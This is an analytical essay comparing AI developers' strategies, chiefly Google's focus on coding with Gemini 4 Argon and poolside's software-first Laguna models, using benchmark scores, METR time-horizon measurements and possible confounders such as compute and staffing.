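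Pichai had also said that Google's next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June. It still hadn't been released in September. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) relayed a report that month that Google had discarded several candidates because they didn't improve enough on its smaller Flash models. Flash models take less computing power to modify, so several teams could test ideas on them at once. By then, Google's best public model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score.

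On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a score of 53 on the index, the same as GPT-6 Astra and 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous large model. On Terminal Bench 4, in which an agent works by typing commands, Google's score rose from about 4% to 57%. Its accuracy on factual questions fell by 5 points, to 50%, although Argon rarely made up an answer when it lacked the correct one.

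Google caught up with OpenAI on this index about six months after it formed the coding team, largely by improving the skills Pichai had said were weak. This suggests that working on coding and agents is an effective way to raise a broad score. It doesn't show that improving those skills improves a model's other abilities, since the index includes agentic tasks.

Google also continued multimodal training. Argon accepts images, video and speech, though it answers only in text. Kavukcuoglu (2026) nevertheless introduced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense".

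### Did Google fall behind on purpose?

Alberto offers a more dramatic explanation in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*. He suggests that Google left the race to automate AI research because Demis Hassabis saw coding agents as at best a detour on the way to AGI and was steering the company towards world models. He points to Google's slow releases, the departure of several prominent employees and an underwhelming developer conference. He calls the argument "informed speculation" and says nobody at Google will officially confirm it.

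Google seems more likely to be trying to catch up in coding than withdrawing from it. Hassabis has said that DeepMind is pushing hard on coding, though he also thinks a full AGI system must understand the physical world. Brin's memo describes self-improving AI as a goal. Google also discarded versions of Gemini 3.5 Pro because they weren't good enough, which it would have had little reason to do if it had stopped competing. When it released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, it said that loops of AI agents had helped evaluate and refine the models.

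The coding team had existed since April, when Hassabis was still running DeepMind, so Argon's release the month after he stopped is weak evidence of a change of policy. A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be right if his interest in world models made Google slower to take coding agents seriously. Release dates can't settle that, because they don't show whether a company started late by choice or by mistake.

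### Poolside's first public models

Poolside comes closest to a pure test of the software-first strategy. It worked mainly for government customers for its first three years and released its first widely available models in April 2026. In July it released Laguna S 2.1, a 118-billion-parameter model. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) compares the model with general-purpose models, including Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

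| Test | Laguna S 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work by typed commands) | 70.2% | 64.0% | 80% | 88.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 59.4% | 55.4% | 61.5% | 80.3% |
| DeepSWE (longer software tasks) | 40.4% | 9.0% | 53.3% | 70.0% |
| SWE Atlas (questions about a codebase) | 46.2% | 27.2% | 42.2% | – |
| Toolathlon Verified (use of varied tools) | 49.7% | 55.9% | 75.6% | – |

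Laguna beats the much larger DeepSeek model on all four software tests, so poolside trains strong coding models for their size. DeepSeek scores higher on Toolathlon, the test least like programming. Laguna also nearly matches Muse Spark on SWE-Bench Pro but trails it by 26 points on Toolathlon, as one would expect if much of Laguna's skill were specific to software. The pattern isn't universal, because Laguna beats Inkling, a general model with 975 billion parameters, on Toolathlon by 49.7% to 45.5%. The comparison is also loose, since poolside ran Laguna in its own harness and took the best published score for every other model.

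Poolside's model Laguna has one striking result outside software, a proof of the conjecture in Erdős Problem 397. GPT-5.2 Pro found a proof in January 2026, but it was apparently not in Laguna's training data, which *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model* in The Decoder notes ended in November 2025. This is a single success that Poolside chose to publish, however, and practising many subjects improves mathematics, so the proof may not be due to training on code.

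The same article quotes poolside's view that it had improved the model's behaviour, with "more verification, less taking things for granted", though not necessarily its intelligence. These habits could be useful in an office or a laboratory. But the scores poolside published with the model cover only coding and agent work, not law, medicine, writing or images, so they can't test the company's founding belief that software skill will extend to every other field.

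The best general-purpose models are also better than Laguna at software, and Poolside (2026) concedes that its model is "not yet at the frontier". This is only weak evidence against the idea that concentrating on software is enough to get ahead, because Kimi K3, which scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, has more than twenty times as many parameters as Laguna.

Some companies have made the opposite choice. The Chinese company HiDream avoids coding and trains one network on text, images, video and other signals, according to TMTPost's promotional article *不卷coding，卷原生多模态世界模型*. It raised more than 2.1 billion yuan in three months. The article's main evidence is that about 85% of the content HiDream's system generates is usable, which can't be compared with any of poolside's scores. Neither company has published a result that would test its larger claim.

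### Who leads on broad tests?

Three companies with different histories now get similar scores on broad tests of office and professional work. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* reports the Vals Index from October 2026, when Google made Argon generally available. The index covers fields such as finance, coding, law and tax, and weights them by their share of the American economy. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* describes GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 2 November. Its tasks come from eleven fields, and agents have up to eight hours per task.

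| Developer | Vals Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 66.97% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Google | 68.90% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 10.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| OpenAI | 63.13% (GPT-6 Astra) | 9.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Scores differ much less between companies than between the tests. Every model scored zero on law in GDPx, although law is one of the fields in the Vals Index. GDPx requires an agent to find what it needs in a realistic workplace, sometimes among thousands of files, so it measures whether the agent can do a whole job.

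The ranking in GDPx also depends on the safety filters that stop models from helping with dangerous requests. According to SemiAnalysis, these filters held back Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra ranks first if the three fields where they intervened are excluded. Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, so they have some interest in showing that models still have plenty to learn.

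Neither test measures much of a model's ability to see and hear, and results in those areas don't closely match the companies' strategies. In Google's published comparisons, Argon beats its rivals in multimodal understanding as well as in coding. Yet OpenAI, which gave up its video generator, makes the general models that did so well in the robot-arm and humanoid tests. A company's emphasis on video doesn't reliably predict how well its general models perform on physical tasks.

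### Is progress in software faster than elsewhere?

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for several kinds of task by fitting a curve to published scores. Without the correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, the curve is

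$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.6 succeeds on 50% of 100-minute tasks, 35% of 200-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks.

| Kind of task | Horizon in the first half of 2025 | Time to double |
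|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop software | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

Models were about as far along in mathematics and science questions as in software, and in all three a program can easily score the answers. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which also makes it easier to improve models' performance on them with reinforcement learning. It therefore expects models to find real tasks harder than benchmark tasks in the same field.

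Self-driving clearly improved the slowest. Its horizon doubled every 20 months, which amounts to 2.3-fold growth in two years, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. Tesla's cars collect an enormous amount of video, so having plenty of sensory data evidently doesn't guarantee fast progress. But the comparison is a little unfair to Tesla, because a driver must almost never fail, while a programmer can run the tests and try again.

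METR couldn't estimate a time horizon for understanding video. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so questions about much longer videos were only somewhat harder. A question about an hour-long film might concern only two short scenes.

Computer use was far behind software but improving about as fast. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* noted that the best systems at the time completed only a little over 40% of OSWorld's simple computer tasks, which take people a median of 112 seconds. OSWorld's creators had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which can make an agent fail even when it has chosen the right action.

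The harder OSWorld 2.0 gives a very rough idea of progress since then. The best agent in its original tests completed 20.6% of tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours. If $\beta$ is again 0.6, the horizon is about 20 minutes, up from perhaps two minutes in early 2025. This is only a guess, because the formula assumes that short tasks are easier, and many short OSWorld 2.0 tasks were hard for the agents. But it suggests that computer use has been improving quickly without catching up with software.

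*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures mostly concern software. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and expects the length of task models can finish to be very different in other fields (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

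The update also included tasks that require judgement and have no clear right answer, and models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its employees found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks involve only text, so the lack of video can't easily explain the failures.

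AI's performance on real work may lag behind its benchmark results, even within software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's trend implies. From June to October, the length of research task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than that trend predicts. His argument leaves out Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data and which METR believes has about doubled its pace. But he is probably right that clear-cut benchmark tasks make AI look more capable than it is at messy work.

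### What else could explain the results?

Computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that poolside trained its first public models on 30 trillion tokens, so it isn't short of text. But a model of Laguna's size costs far less to train than one with trillions of parameters. With OpenAI's budget, poolside's models might be much better at everything, including tasks unrelated to software.

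Staff also affect results, so a strategy can look successful simply because the company moved its best people onto it. Poolside's applied research group had about 60 people in April 2026. When Google wanted to improve at coding, it could put the former head of its pretraining in charge and involve one of its founders.

A popular coding product also brings in data. When developers use it on real projects, the company can see where its model fails and use those failures to train the next model. Pichai thought this was part of why Google fell behind. The advantage doesn't depend on code being better training material than video, since a company whose video editor had millions of professional users might learn just as much from them about long, complicated work.

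The most serious problem is that the leading companies all combine training on code with training on other media, such as images and video. GPT-6 Astra can process images, and Argon learned to handle video and speech as well as code. No company has a leading model trained almost entirely on code or mainly on video. Anyone comparing OpenAI with Google is therefore comparing two mixtures, and neither company publishes its proportions.

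The developers' results so far are more useful for ruling out strong claims than for measuring which strategy works better. Google had capable multimodal models but still lagged on long tasks, so multimodal training at Google's scale didn't by itself produce the ability to do them.

Changes within a single company are also more informative than comparisons between companies, because fewer other factors vary. Google's rise after it focused on coding is the best example, though it also had five more months of research and a new generation of models. Poolside, which already has a larger Laguna model in pretraining, could provide a clearer example. If it published scores for legal, medical and office work before and after practice on software, outsiders could see how far that practice carries over to other work.
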